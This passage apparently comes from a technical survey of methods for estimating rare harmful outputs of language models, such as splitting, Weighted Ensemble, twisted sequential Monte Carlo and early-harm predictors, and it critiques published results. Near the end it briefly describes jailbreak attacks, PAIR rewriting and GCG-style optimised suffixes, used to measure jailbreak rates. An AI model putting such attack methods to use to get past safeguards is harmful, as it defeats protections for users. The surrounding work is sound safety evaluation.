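6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at each checkpoint. When the responses are complete, add up the weights of those that show the event.

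Suppose a model writes children's stories and we want the probability p of a violent ending. At the only checkpoint, 1% of prefixes have turned dark, and 5% of those lead to a violent ending. None of the other prefixes do, so p = 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴.

With 1,000 particles, about ten prefixes are dark at the checkpoint, and together they have a weight of 0.01. We allocate 500 particles to each of two bins, dark and ordinary. Each copy of a dark prefix then has a weight of 0.01/500, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. About 25 of the 500 dark continuations end violently, which gives an estimate of 25 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁴.

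Direct Monte Carlo with 1,000 samples would produce an average of 0.5 violent endings, so its relative error is about 141%. Splitting estimates two fractions. The squared relative error is 0.99/(1,000 × 0.01) = 0.099 for the share of prefixes that are dark, and 0.95/(500 × 0.05) = 0.038 for the share of continuations of dark prefixes that end violently. These add up to 0.137, so the relative error with splitting is about 37%. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 14,600 samples to match it.

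Further copying would help very little, because most of the remaining error comes from having only about ten dark prefixes. Even if nearly all 1,000 continuations went to dark prefixes, the error would fall only to about 34%.

### Fixed checkpoints or first crossings

Weighted Ensemble pauses all responses at the same token counts. Splitting can instead copy a response from the token where its guiding score first crosses a level, as in the step-by-step processes that Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues studied.

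The choice matters when a score rises only briefly. Suppose checkpoints come every 20 tokens, and a character in a story picks up a knife at token 25 and puts it away at token 35. By token 40 the score is low again, so Weighted Ensemble gives this story no extra copies. Splitting at the first crossing would copy the story at token 25, while the character is still holding the knife, and some of the copies might turn violent.

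However, finding the first crossing means scoring the text after every token. A 200-token response would need 200 scores, compared with nine at intermediate checkpoints 20 tokens apart. The scores must also be comparable between short and long prefixes. Classifier noise is a bigger problem too, because one falsely high score among the 200 is enough to trigger copying.

Splitting by levels discards responses that never cross the next level, so it misses any response that reaches the event without crossing the last level, unless the program counts the event itself as a crossing. Weighted Ensemble keeps at least one particle in every occupied bin, including low-scoring ones, so a response that looks harmless until its last sentence can still count towards the estimate.

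### Why a poor guiding score does not cause bias

The proof that Weighted Ensemble is unbiased uses the prefix value, which is the probability that a response beginning with a given prefix will end in the rare event. The program doesn't need to know this value. Write ψ(x) for the value of prefix x, and consider the weighted total over all particles,

S = Σ w_i ψ(x_i).

- **At the start**, every particle is an empty response with prefix value p. The weights add up to 1, so S = p.
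- **Generating more text** leaves the expected total unchanged, because a prefix's value is the average of the values it could have a few tokens later. For instance, a prefix with a value of 0.02 might have a 10% chance of rising to 0.11 and a 90% chance of falling to 0.01. The average is 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.02.
- **Copying** also leaves it unchanged. Suppose that prefix i has weight w_i in a bin with total weight W and n places. On average the program draws it n × w_i/W times, and each copy gets a weight of W/n. The expected weight of its copies is therefore n × (w_i/W) × (W/n) = w_i.
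- **At the end**, a response has value 1 if it shows the event and 0 if it doesn't, so S is the estimate itself.

The expected total therefore stays at p throughout, for any number of particles. The bins cancel out of the calculation, so even a useless guiding score gives an unbiased estimate, though it may be very noisy. The program can also change the guiding score between checkpoints.

The proof requires the program to choose the bins and the number of places using only information available at the current checkpoint. The program can't finish the responses, check which ones failed, and go back to copy their prefixes. Every occupied bin must also get at least one place, because deleting a bin would remove its weight and make the estimate too low on average. Finally, the model must continue the responses with the same decoding settings that define the probability.

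### When copying makes the estimate worse

Copying helps only if the prefix at the checkpoint helps predict how the response will end. Suppose the event depends only on the last token, which has a 5 × 10⁻⁴ probability of being the dangerous one regardless of what came before. The event's overall probability is the same as in the earlier example, and 1% of prefixes still turn dark, but a dark prefix is now no more likely than any other to end in the event.

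If we still give 500 places to dark prefixes, half of the continuations represent only 1% of the probability, and the other 500 represent the remaining 99%. The relative error rises to about 198%, which is worse than the 141% from direct sampling.

Liu and colleagues derive a formula that covers both cases. With many particles, the variance of the estimate is close to σ²/N, where

σ² = U_0 + Σ_k C_k, and C_k = Σ_b (π_b² / α_b) H_b.

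U_0 is the variance of the prefix value at the first checkpoint among ordinary responses. The first sum runs over the checkpoints at which the program copies, and the second runs over the bins at each of those checkpoints. π_b is the probability that an ordinary response falls in bin b, and α_b is the share of particles that the program gives that bin. H_b measures how much the prefix values of the responses now in the bin will vary at the next checkpoint. It is large if the responses in the bin already have very different prefix values, or if the next stretch of text will change those values a lot.

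In the first story example, U_0 is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05², or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The dark bin adds (0.01²/0.5) × 0.0475, or about 0.95 × 10⁻⁵, and the ordinary bin adds nothing because none of its responses can lead to the event. Dividing the total by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 1.85 × 10⁻⁴, or 37% of p, as before.

The best allocation gives each bin a share proportional to π_b√H_b. This would send nearly every particle to the dark bin in the first example and 99% of them to the ordinary bin in the last-token example. But H_b depends on the unknown prefix values, so Liu and colleagues use equal shares. With equal shares, finer bins can increase the error, because doubling the number of bins reduces a checkpoint's contribution only if it cuts the sum of π_b²H_b by more than half.

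The copying step also adds random error. When N particles with equal weights share a bin with N places, drawing with replacement loses about 37% of them and duplicates others. This is very harmful once the outcome is settled, because the program may then discard some of the few responses that are certain to show the event. If all particles share one bin, each resampling after that point adds as much variance as direct sampling has, so five would make the variance six times as large.

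Drawing without replacement may reduce this error. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) uses it to convert a model's probabilities over tokens into probabilities over other units of text, such as words. This requires adding up the probabilities of many token sequences, so the program keeps a random subset and reweights it to avoid bias. On encyclopaedic text, this method balanced computation and variance better than methods that sampled one continuation per prefix and then resampled with replacement. That task doesn't involve rare events, so the advantage may not carry over to Weighted Ensemble.

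Liu and colleagues also prove that the estimate approaches the true probability as N grows. Their bound on the variance is K/(2aN), where K is the number of segments between checkpoints and a is the smallest share of particles that any bin receives. With 20 segments, ten equal bins and 14,336 particles, the bound allows a standard deviation of about 0.08, which is far too large to be useful for measuring a probability near 10⁻⁵. The formula for σ² is more informative but assumes fixed bins. Liu and colleagues form many of their bins by clustering the current prefixes, so they treat the formula as an approximation.

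### Copies with the same ancestors

Copies of a prefix share all the text up to the checkpoint, so their outcomes are correlated. In the first story example, we see about 25 violent endings among the 500 dark continuations. The relative error is 37%, compared with about 20% if the continuations were independent, because all 500 descend from about ten prefixes.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose that one dark prefix in ten introduces a weapon and ends violently half the time, while the other nine never end violently. Dark prefixes still end violently 5% of the time on average, so p hasn't changed. But with 1,000 starting particles, there is a 37% chance that none introduces a weapon, which makes the estimate zero. The relative error rises to about 102%. Yet a run with one weapon prefix among ten dark ones will still produce about 25 violent endings and look as precise as before.

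With many checkpoints, the final responses may all descend from a handful of early sentences. Judging the estimate's precision by the number of events at the end therefore makes it look too precise. To measure the error properly, a tester has to run the algorithm several times from the start and compare the results.

### The story test

Liu and colleagues ran their main test on TinyStories-33M, a larger version of the children's story model that Dorman and colleagues studied. The prompt describes a girl who finds a huge old cabinet and tries to open it, "when suddenly". The rare event was a continuation that a toxicity classifier, ToxiGuardrail, scored above a fixed threshold. Each run used 14,336 samples, and they estimated a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from 1,048,576 separate direct samples.

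Liu and colleagues compared several guiding scores. The simplest is the classifier's score for the text so far, but this is not very informative at first, since a story that will turn toxic may begin like any other. They therefore also used the model's hidden representations, the vectors it computes inside its layers as it generates text. These may contain information about where the text is heading before the words show it. The program groups similar vectors into bins by k-means clustering, which avoids the need to train a predictor.

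The hybrid scores use hidden representations before the eighth checkpoint and the classifier from then on. One version averages the vectors over all the tokens generated so far, another uses only the newest token's vector, and a third joins the newest token's vectors from two layers. As a control, the experiment also assigned prefixes to bins at random.

They compared these with two importance sampling methods, which steer generation towards the event: twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns a function to steer by, and LMTailRisk, from Angell and colleagues. The gain in the table is the number of direct samples that would give the same variance, divided by the number used. The row for direct Monte Carlo and the gains for the two steering methods are calculated here with the same formula.

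| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Spread between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Hybrid, layer 4, average over tokens | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Hybrid, newest token, two layers | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Hybrid, newest token, layer 3 | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Classifier score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
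| Random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.63 |

The best guiding score gave a gain of 2.16, so direct sampling would need about twice as many samples for the same accuracy. This is a small gain for such a rare event. A single run still had a relative error of about 161%, compared with 237% for direct sampling. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 3.7 million samples with the best hybrid and 8.1 million with direct sampling.

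Weighted Ensemble does much better when measured by how often it finds the event. The best hybrid returned an estimate of zero in only 2.9% of runs, while direct sampling would do so in 84%. But because the estimates were so widely spread, most of the nonzero ones must have been well below the true value, with a few far above it.

The differences between the averages and the reference value cannot be used to rank the methods, although Liu and colleagues emphasise how close the averages came. The three hybrid averages differ from the reference by 1.0% to 4.3%, compared with 50% for the classifier alone and 73% for random bins. But the reference value, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, is based on only about 13 events, so its relative error is about 28%. Over 40 runs, the standard errors of the averages range from about 25% of the reference value for the best hybrid to 89% for random bins. Even the 73% difference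 is therefore consistent with chance, as expected from an unbiased method.

The spread between runs is a better basis for comparison, and it favours the hybrid scores over the classifier alone. But the size of the gain is uncertain. The formula uses the reference probability, which is based on 13 events and has a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. That uncertainty alone means the gain of 2.16 could be anywhere between about 1.2 and 3.7. The number of runs is also unclear. Liu and colleagues report 40, but the percentages 2.9%, 5.9%, 8.8% and 91.2% correspond to 1, 2, 3 and 31 runs out of 34.

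The hybrids in the table are also a selection from a larger set of layers, averages and switching points. The best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. A tester measuring an unknown probability couldn't choose a guiding score by comparing it with a reference.

The share of final responses showing the event and the reported effective sample size are also misleading measures in the comparison. With the classifier as the only guide, 97.3% of the final responses showed the event, the highest share of any method, yet the gain was only 0.38. The program had probably filled the population with descendants of a few toxic prefixes. The effective sample size, which should measure how many independent events an estimate rests on, was 751 for this method and 752 for the best hybrid. For random bins it was 4,085, which can't be a count of effective events because only about 0.1% of the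 14,336 final responses, or roughly 14, showed the event.

Liu and colleagues also estimated C_k, the variance that each checkpoint contributes. They estimated a prefix's value by adding up the final weights of its descendants that showed the event and dividing by the prefix's own weight. The hybrids had lower contributions than the classifier alone at most checkpoints. Random bins had a contribution of zero in the same plot, even though they gave the least accurate estimates. Most of those runs found no events, so every estimated prefix value was zero and there was no variation. A low C_k is therefore a good sign only if the run has found the event often enough.

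### Harmful requests to a larger model

Liu and colleagues also tested safety-trained models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests with its own automatic judge. For the hybrid score, they averaged the final layer's vectors over tokens. They had chosen this option because it did fairly well in the story tests, and fixing it in advance makes this a fairer test. They ran each method five times, with 1,024 samples per run, and used 10,000 direct samples as the reference.

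The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one prompt from each of three categories. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's results, give the spread between hybrid runs and the error of direct sampling at the same 1,024 samples, both as percentages of the reference probability.

| Category | Reference probability | Hybrid estimate and spread | Hybrid spread | Direct sampling error |
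|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52% | 20% | 19% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76% | 20% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07% | 27% | 62% |

For the two events with probabilities near 3%, Weighted Ensemble was no better than direct sampling. These events are common enough that 1,024 ordinary responses would contain about 27 of one and 39 of the other. In the hate and harassment category, 2.33% of Weighted Ensemble's final responses showed the event, fewer than the 3.79% that direct sampling would produce.

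The hybrid averages were 14% and 16% below the reference for these two events. The average of five direct runs would typically be within about 9% and 7% of the true value. With the classifier as the only guide, the averages were 32% and 46% too low, about three standard errors in each case, which is surprising for an unbiased method. With so few runs, the most likely explanation is probably that the estimates are skewed, with most of them low and an occasional one very high.

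The result for illegal goods, which had a probability of one in 400, was more promising. The spread of the hybrid's estimates was less than half of direct sampling's error, which corresponds to a gain of about five. But this spread is very uncertain because it comes from five runs. Even if the estimates were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 0.6 to 15.

The hybrid came closer to the reference than both steering methods in all three categories. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo was off by 54% to 100%, and LMTailRisk by 31% to 129%. For the two common events, direct sampling would probably have beaten all three methods, so the hybrid's lead there doesn't show that splitting is worth using.

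### Changing the definition of the event

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage if the definition of harm changes after a run. The final responses and their weights represent the model's original distribution, whatever event guided the copying. A tester can therefore grade the same responses by a new rule and add up the weights of those that now count, without generating more text. The proof that this estimate is unbiased also applies to the new event, because the old guiding score was only one of many possible ways to choose the bins.

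Liu and colleagues tested this with the rhinoceros story that Dorman and colleagues used. They ran each method with a toxicity threshold of 5, then lowered the threshold and reused the samples. The table shows how far each average was from the result of directly sampling about a million responses.

| Threshold | Reference probability | Weighted Ensemble (layer 4 hybrid) | Weighted Ensemble (classifier only) | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | LMTailRisk |
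|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7% | 0.6% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8% | 5.5% | 16.0% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.8% | 3.5% | 37.3% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2% | 14.1% | 60.9% | 58.1% |

The reference estimate has an error of about 15% at the original threshold, which is too large to distinguish the methods. At a threshold of 3, it is based on about 300 events and has an error of about 6%, so an underestimate of around 60% is a real failure. The steering methods had concentrated on stories that scored at least 5 and rarely produced the milder ones that now also counted. An ideal steering method would produce only samples that show the original event, so it would never produce a response that only the new definition covers. A real one may occasionally produce such responses, with very large weights.

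Weighted Ensemble handles a lowered threshold easily because the program has already copied stories that were on their way to a higher score. If the new event were unrelated to toxicity, such as revealing a password, the estimate would still be unbiased. But it could be less accurate than direct sampling, because the extra copies of dark stories would be as wasteful as in the last-token example.

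The tester must also choose the new definition without looking at the responses. Suppose the tester reads the final stories, notices a strange phrase in one with a large weight, and defines the event as a story containing that phrase. The estimate would be too high on average, because the tester would only choose phrases that had appeared.

### Stored computation

As a model generates text, it stores vectors for each earlier token in a key-value cache and uses them to compute the next token. When a response is split, each copy can continue from its parent's cache, so the model doesn't have to process the prefix again. Weighted Ensemble with N particles then generates about as many tokens as N direct samples.

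The caches take up a lot of memory. At 16-bit precision, Llama-3.1-8B stores about 131 kilobytes per token, so 1,024 separate responses of 200 tokens need about 27 gigabytes. Copies can save memory by sharing the cache for the text they have in common. If the program discards the caches between checkpoints, the model has to reprocess every prefix after each checkpoint.

The guiding score can add more computation. If a classifier has to read the whole text at each of 20 evenly spaced points, including the end, it processes about ten times as many tokens as it would by grading only the finished response. Using hidden representations avoids most of this work because the model has already computed them, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Without that access, Liu and colleagues suggest using the classifier alone or clustering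 the text with a separate embedding model. They also report that Weighted Ensemble took less time than the two steering methods, since it needs no training. That comparison doesn't show whether a twofold gain over direct sampling would remain after accounting for the computation used in scoring.

### When copies do not diverge

Copies are useful only if they go on to produce different text. In a predictable passage, they may stay identical for some time. If the model gives the likeliest token a probability of 0.99 at each step, a copy has an 82% chance of following the likeliest path for the next 20 tokens. Lowering the temperature raises that chance. Copies of a finished response can't diverge, so the program should record the response's weight and outcome and use its place for an unfinished one.

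With greedy decoding, copies never diverge, so the program has to vary the prompts instead. If the prompt distribution comes from a language model that writes prompts one token at a time, the program could do this without Markov chain moves by putting its checkpoints inside the prompt. Copies of a half-written prompt would then diverge as usual, and the weights would work as before. It would be difficult to find a guiding score that predicts from half a prompt how the model under test will answer the whole prompt.

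## Which scores can tell that a text is approaching harm?

Splitting needs an event score for finished texts and a guiding score for choosing which particles to copy. A poor guiding score only adds noise to the estimate, but the method measures the wrong probability if the event score is poor. Testers often use one harm classifier for both, although most harm classifiers are trained only to judge finished texts.

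### The ideal guide

The prefix value is the ideal guide for an unfinished response. If a program could compute it exactly, it could group prefixes of equal value into the same bin. This would remove the error that Liu and colleagues' variance formula attributes to mixed bins, leaving only the error from the randomness of the text not yet generated.

A finished, harmless response has no future, so its closeness to harm depends on how the program changes it. Suppose the program regrows responses from a random cut, and write v for the prefix value. Before the length correction, the chance that one move on response y produces the event is

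(1/|y|) · Σ v(y_{≤c}), with c running from 0 to |y| − 1.

This is the average prefix value over all the places where the program could cut. Two harmless responses can have the same harm score but very different averages. One might refuse from the first word, while the other prepares to answer and refuses only at the end.

Some tasks have an exact measure of progress. *LatticeBridge* (2026) generates sequences that must satisfy formal constraints, and it tracks each sequence with an automaton, a set of states and rules that records which requirements the text has met so far. No one has written such rules for harm, so a tester has to use a classifier or train a predictor.

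### Why harm classifiers misjudge unfinished text

A classifier trained on complete responses estimates how harmful a text is so far, but most harmful responses start harmlessly. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well harm can be predicted from the start of a response. They had three large models judge complete responses and kept only those on which all three agreed. They then gave the same judges just the prompt and the first ten tokens of each response. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses to HarmEval, a set of harmful prompts, two of the judges matched their own full-text verdict 76% of the time and the third 67%. Answering "harmless" every time would have scored 60%.

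The reported accuracies and F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) imply that the test set had 34 harmful responses and 52 harmless ones. From the first ten tokens of each response, the three judges caught 14, 13 and 6 of the harmful ones, with one false alarm among the three. Their early verdicts were therefore too mild, and splitting based on them would treat many dangerous prefixes the same as safe ones.

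Scores can also lose information near 0 and 1. A classifier usually converts a logit into a probability, which preserves the ranking until rounding merges different values. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so all logits above about 6.2 tie. Using the logit itself avoids these ties. Judges that give whole-number grades create larger ties, which lead to plateaus.

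Refusals cause a different kind of error. A response may begin "Sure, I can help with that" and then decline, or begin with a refusal and then give the dangerous answer as fiction. Suppose that 1% of responses seem to comply at first, and one in 1,000 of those ends in harm. The other 99% open with a refusal, and one in 10,000 of those ends in harm. The guide correctly ranks apparent compliance as ten times more dangerous, but 91% of the harm follows a refusal. If the program divides its samples equally between the two groups, it needs about 1.8 times as many as direct Monte Carlo for the same accuracy.

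### What happens when the classifier is wrong about the event

Suppose that harm has probability 10⁻⁶, and that the event classifier catches every case but wrongly flags one harmless text in 10,000. The probability of a flagged text is

10⁻⁶ + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

Splitting would estimate this probability, which is about a hundred times too high, and 99% of its hits would be false positives. Adding particles would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

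Direct Monte Carlo with the same classifier has the same error from false positives. The error is easier to overlook with splitting, which can estimate probabilities far below any false-positive rate that the classifier's developers have measured. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 10⁻⁶, a tester would have to run the classifier on about three million harmless texts and get no false positives. The texts would also have to come from the model under test, because a classifier that is accurate on news articles may misclassify a model's medical advice.

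Real cases of harm may also disappear from the final population. If 1% of the probability above the last level comes from harmful texts, 1,000 independent particles would include about ten of them. But splitting produces particles that share ancestors, so all 1,000 may descend from texts that the classifier wrongly scores as harmful.

One remedy is to have people or a stronger model check the final particles, then multiply the estimate by the weighted share that they confirm as harmful. If 1% of the hits are real, estimating this share with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 9,900 checks, even if the particles are independent.

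A second classifier can reduce the number of checks. If it also flags 1% of the first classifier's false alarms, the probability that both flag a text is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and half of these hits are real. However, two classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the second also flags 30% of the false alarms, 97% of the remaining hits are still false.

Neither remedy finds harmful texts that the first classifier scored too low, because those texts never reach the last level. A tester could also check a random sample of the texts discarded at each level and add the share that is harmful to the estimate. But nine-tenths of all responses fall below the first level, and ruling out a harm rate of 10⁻⁶ among them would take about three million checks.

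The tester can instead report the event as "flagged by this classifier at this threshold". Liu and colleagues define toxicity this way in their story tests. The estimate then has no classifier error by definition, and it can be useful for comparing two versions of a model. But the comparison would mislead if one version wrote more of the harmless text that sets off false alarms.

### Learning a guide with twisted sequential Monte Carlo

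A program can learn from examples to predict how a response will end, instead of relying on an existing classifier. The obvious way is to generate many responses, label every prefix with how its response ended, and train a network to predict the label. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with a new one that several later methods build on.

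Sequential Monte Carlo is a family of methods that extend a weighted population step by step and copy its members according to their weights. The twisted version adds a twist function ψ_t, a learned function of the first t tokens that approximates the prefix value up to a constant. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start K empty responses and set ψ_0 to 1.
2. Add a token to each response, drawn from a proposal q. This can be the original model p or a distribution that favours harmful continuations.
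3. Give each response x the weight

   w_t = [p(x_t | x_{<t}) / q(x_t | x_{<t})] × [ψ_t(x_{≤t}) / ψ_{t−1}(x_{<t})].

The first ratio corrects for the proposal, and the second measures how much the new token has raised the predicted chance of harm.
4. Draw K responses from the population, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Go back to step 2.
5. At the last token, replace ψ_t in the weight with 1 if the response shows the event and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is the product of the average weights from all steps.

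Along any one response, each twist value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the values cancel and a bad twist adds noise but no bias. If the proposal is the original model, the weight is ψ_t/ψ_{t−1}. The method is then splitting without fixed levels, in which a prefix whose predicted danger doubles gets about twice as many copies as one whose predicted danger stays the same.

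Zhao and colleagues also use the twist to choose tokens, drawing each with probability proportional to p(x_t | x_{<t}) · ψ_t(x_{≤t}). With perfect twists, every run would return exactly the true probability. In the earlier example, 1% of stories turn dark and 5% of those end violently, so the true probability is 5 × 10⁻⁴. To see the effect of an imperfect twist, treat the opening as a single token and suppose the twist is 0.05 for dark openings, which is correct, and 10⁻⁴ for ordinary ones, which should be 0.

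The program now chooses a dark opening 83% of the time instead of 1%. Every opening gets the weight 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴, or 5.99 × 10⁻⁴. If the original model then finishes the stories, a violent one gets a final weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and any other gets 0. The average final weight is 0.835 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.835. Multiplying this by 5.99 × 10⁻⁴ gives 5 × 10⁻⁴, the correct value.

A twist that is too low does more damage. Suppose half of all harmful responses begin with a refusal, and the twist is a thousand times too low for those openings but otherwise perfect. Only about one steered response in 1,000 would then begin with a refusal. With 100 particles, about nine runs in ten would contain no refusals and would estimate half the true probability. The remaining runs would give estimates that are far too high.

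The training method, contrastive twist learning, is designed to avoid such gaps. At each position t, it changes the network's parameters in the direction

E_event[∇ log ψ_t] − E_twist[∇ log ψ_t].

The first average is over prefixes of responses that show the event, and the second is over prefixes that the current twist favours. Training raises the twist on the first group and lowers it on the second until the two groups match. The loss becomes very large if the twist is near zero on a prefix that leads to the event.

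Zhao and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, counting a story as toxic if a classifier put the probability above 99%. Direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one such story. When tokens were sampled from the original model, copying particles according to their twist values gave accurate estimates once there were enough particles. When the twist also guided the sampling of tokens, far fewer particles were enough, and copying made no visible difference. The gain therefore came mainly from steering, which is importance sampling, and hardly at all from splitting.

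A second test, with a gentler definition of toxicity, measured how far the steered stories were from the ideal distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. In its two directions, the divergence was 1.11 and 1.07 for contrastive learning, compared with 3.24 and 2.00 for the simple method of predicting labels. Fine-tuning a model directly to write toxic stories did about as well as contrastive learning, at 1.09 and 1.12.

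*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to mathematics. The method's record on rare events is mixed, since it was less accurate than direct sampling in Liu and colleagues' story test.

### Training before any examples exist

Contrastive learning needs responses that show the event, but a tester who could sample enough of them directly wouldn't need a twist. The program can use its own steered responses as approximate examples, but an untrained twist doesn't steer towards the event, so at first none of these responses show it.

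Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured how quickly accepted examples become rare as a toxicity test gets stricter. They sampled stories from TinyStories-33M and accepted each with probability P^β, where P is a classifier's toxicity probability and a higher β makes the test stricter. At β = 1, they accepted 0.99% of stories, and the accepted stories had an average toxicity of only 0.38. At β = 10, that average rose to 0.91, but the acceptance rate fell to 0.06%.

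The remedy works in rounds. The program trains a twist, generates steered stories, and fine-tunes the language model on them. It then trains a new twist for the fine-tuned model, which produces toxic stories more often. To keep the original target, the program multiplies each story's weight by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the fine-tuned one.

The stories became more toxic with each round, and the divergence between the ideal distribution and the steered one fell from 7.97 to 7.03 and then to 7.02. However, the acceptance rate and the average toxicity imply that the unmodified model's divergence is at most about 6.6, assuming natural logarithms and stories of the same length throughout. By this measure, the steered distributions matched the ideal distribution less well than the original model did. This direction of the divergence increases when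 steering leaves out some kinds of toxic story, so the method may be good at producing toxic examples and still give a poor proposal for estimating their probability.

*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) brings levels into training by working through progressively rarer events. If each threshold on a toxicity score is ten times harder to reach than the last, about 1,000 of 10,000 ordinary responses reach the first threshold, enough to train a first twist. That twist makes the second threshold easier to reach, and so on. In the ideal case, six stages of 10,000 responses would supply examples of an event with probability 10⁻⁶. However, training in stages has the same weakness as splitting. If one kind of failure is missing from the early stages, the trained twist will steer sampling away from it.

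### Early signs in hidden states

Liu and colleagues grouped prefixes by their hidden states without training a predictor. Wang and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether the finished response will be harmful from the hidden states just after the first token. Their method, ForeSight, selects the most informative of the 92,160 numbers in these states, groups those that behave alike, and passes 648 averages to the network. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmEval, as counts calculated from the published scores.

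| Predictor | What it sees | Harmful responses caught (of 34) | False alarms (of 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForeSight | Hidden states after one token | 27 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Prompt and ten tokens | 14 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt and ten tokens | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Prompt and ten tokens | 11 | 0 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Prompt and ten tokens | 6 | 0 |

ForeSight caught the most harmful responses but also raised the most false alarms. For splitting, both matter. If a guide catches a share s of harmful responses and flags a share f of harmless ones, then one round of copying with the best allocation is worth

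1 / (√(fs) + √((1 − f)(1 − s)))²

direct samples per sample, according to Liu and colleagues' variance formula for a rare event. For ForeSight this is about 1.5. For Llama-3.3-70B it is about 1.6 if the false-alarm rate is really zero, and about 1.2 if it is 6%, which 52 harmless responses cannot rule out. As guides, the two may therefore be about equally useful, despite ForeSight's much better F1 score. A program that used the full range of scores instead of a yes or no could do better with either.

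These gains depend on the assumption that rare harm is as predictable as the common harm in this test, where 40% of responses were harmful. For Qwen3-8B, the other model that Wang and colleagues tested, the HarmEval scores imply a test set of 94 responses, of which only one was harmful, which is closer to the rare case. ForeSight flagged the harmful response and one harmless one, which was enough to put its F1 score 27 points above the next best method's.

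The test also had only one response per prompt, so ForeSight may have partly learned which prompts are risky. That is useless for estimating the fixed-prompt probability, where every particle has the same prompt. The first token did add some information, because predictions from the hidden states just before it were less accurate. But the test did not measure how well ForeSight ranks different responses to the same prompt, which a tester would need to know.

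There are two further reasons for caution. ForeSight's F1 score on Llama-3.1-8B was 78.5 on HarmEval but averaged 59 on four other sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues kept only responses on which all three judges agreed, which removed the borderline cases that would fill the middle levels of a splitting run.

### Distances in a learned space

*SCARCE* builds a score from labelled examples of failures and normal behaviour. It turns each text into an embedding and measures how close it is to the failures, using a formula it calls a geometric ruler. One ruler measures how far a text lies along the line from the average normal example to the average failure. Another, PC1, uses the direction in which the embeddings vary most.

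In the main language-model test, Qwen2.5-14B attacked Llama-3.1-8B with PAIR, a method in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. A response counted as a jailbreak if the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gave "unsafe" a probability above 0.80. The embeddings came from the judge's hidden states. The data covered 2,016 requests, 988 of them harmful, with 20 rounds of attack on each.

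The threat model has one parameter, η, the share of users who attack the model. The probability of a jailbreak across all users is approximately η times the jailbreak rate under attack. With η = 10⁻³ and rates of 5% to 25%, this probability is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

Since a high ruler score is not the same thing as a jailbreak, the method estimates the probability of a high score and then corrects it:

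P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring texts that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score high. For η between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, the PC1 ruler's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average.

This is weak evidence that the method can measure rare events, because the events are rare only after their rate is multiplied by η. Jailbreaks under attack are common enough that a tester could measure their rate with a 10% error using 300 to 1,900 independent attacks, then multiply by η.

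The correction also makes close agreement likely. Suppose that n labelled texts include T jailbreaks, that A texts score high, and that B of those are jailbreaks. The corrected estimate is (A/n) × (B/A) / (B/T), which equals T/n whatever score is used. The reference values have an average uncertainty of ±27.9%. If that is a 95% interval, even a perfect but independent estimate would typically differ from them by about 11%. The actual average difference is 2.6%, which suggests that the estimates and the references share much of their data. The paper doesn't describe how the Markov chain changes a text between levels, so the test provides little evidence about whether those changes work.

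A second test used attacks in the style of GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to a request. The PC1 estimate was 42% too low at η = 10⁻³ when it used precision and recall from the PAIR attacks. Recalculating precision and recall on the new attacks reduced the error to 2.93%, but this required labelled examples of those attacks, so their jailbreak rate of 7.6% was already known.

Under assumptions about the Markov chain and the fractions at each level, the *SCARCE* estimate has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the target probability. This guarantee does not limit underestimates, which are the greater worry in a safety test.

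The comparison of rulers is more informative, because it shows false positives at work. If P_b is the share of ordinary users' texts that score high and P_h is the share of attackers' texts that do, the relative error of the corrected estimate is

((1 − η)/η) × (P_b/P_h).

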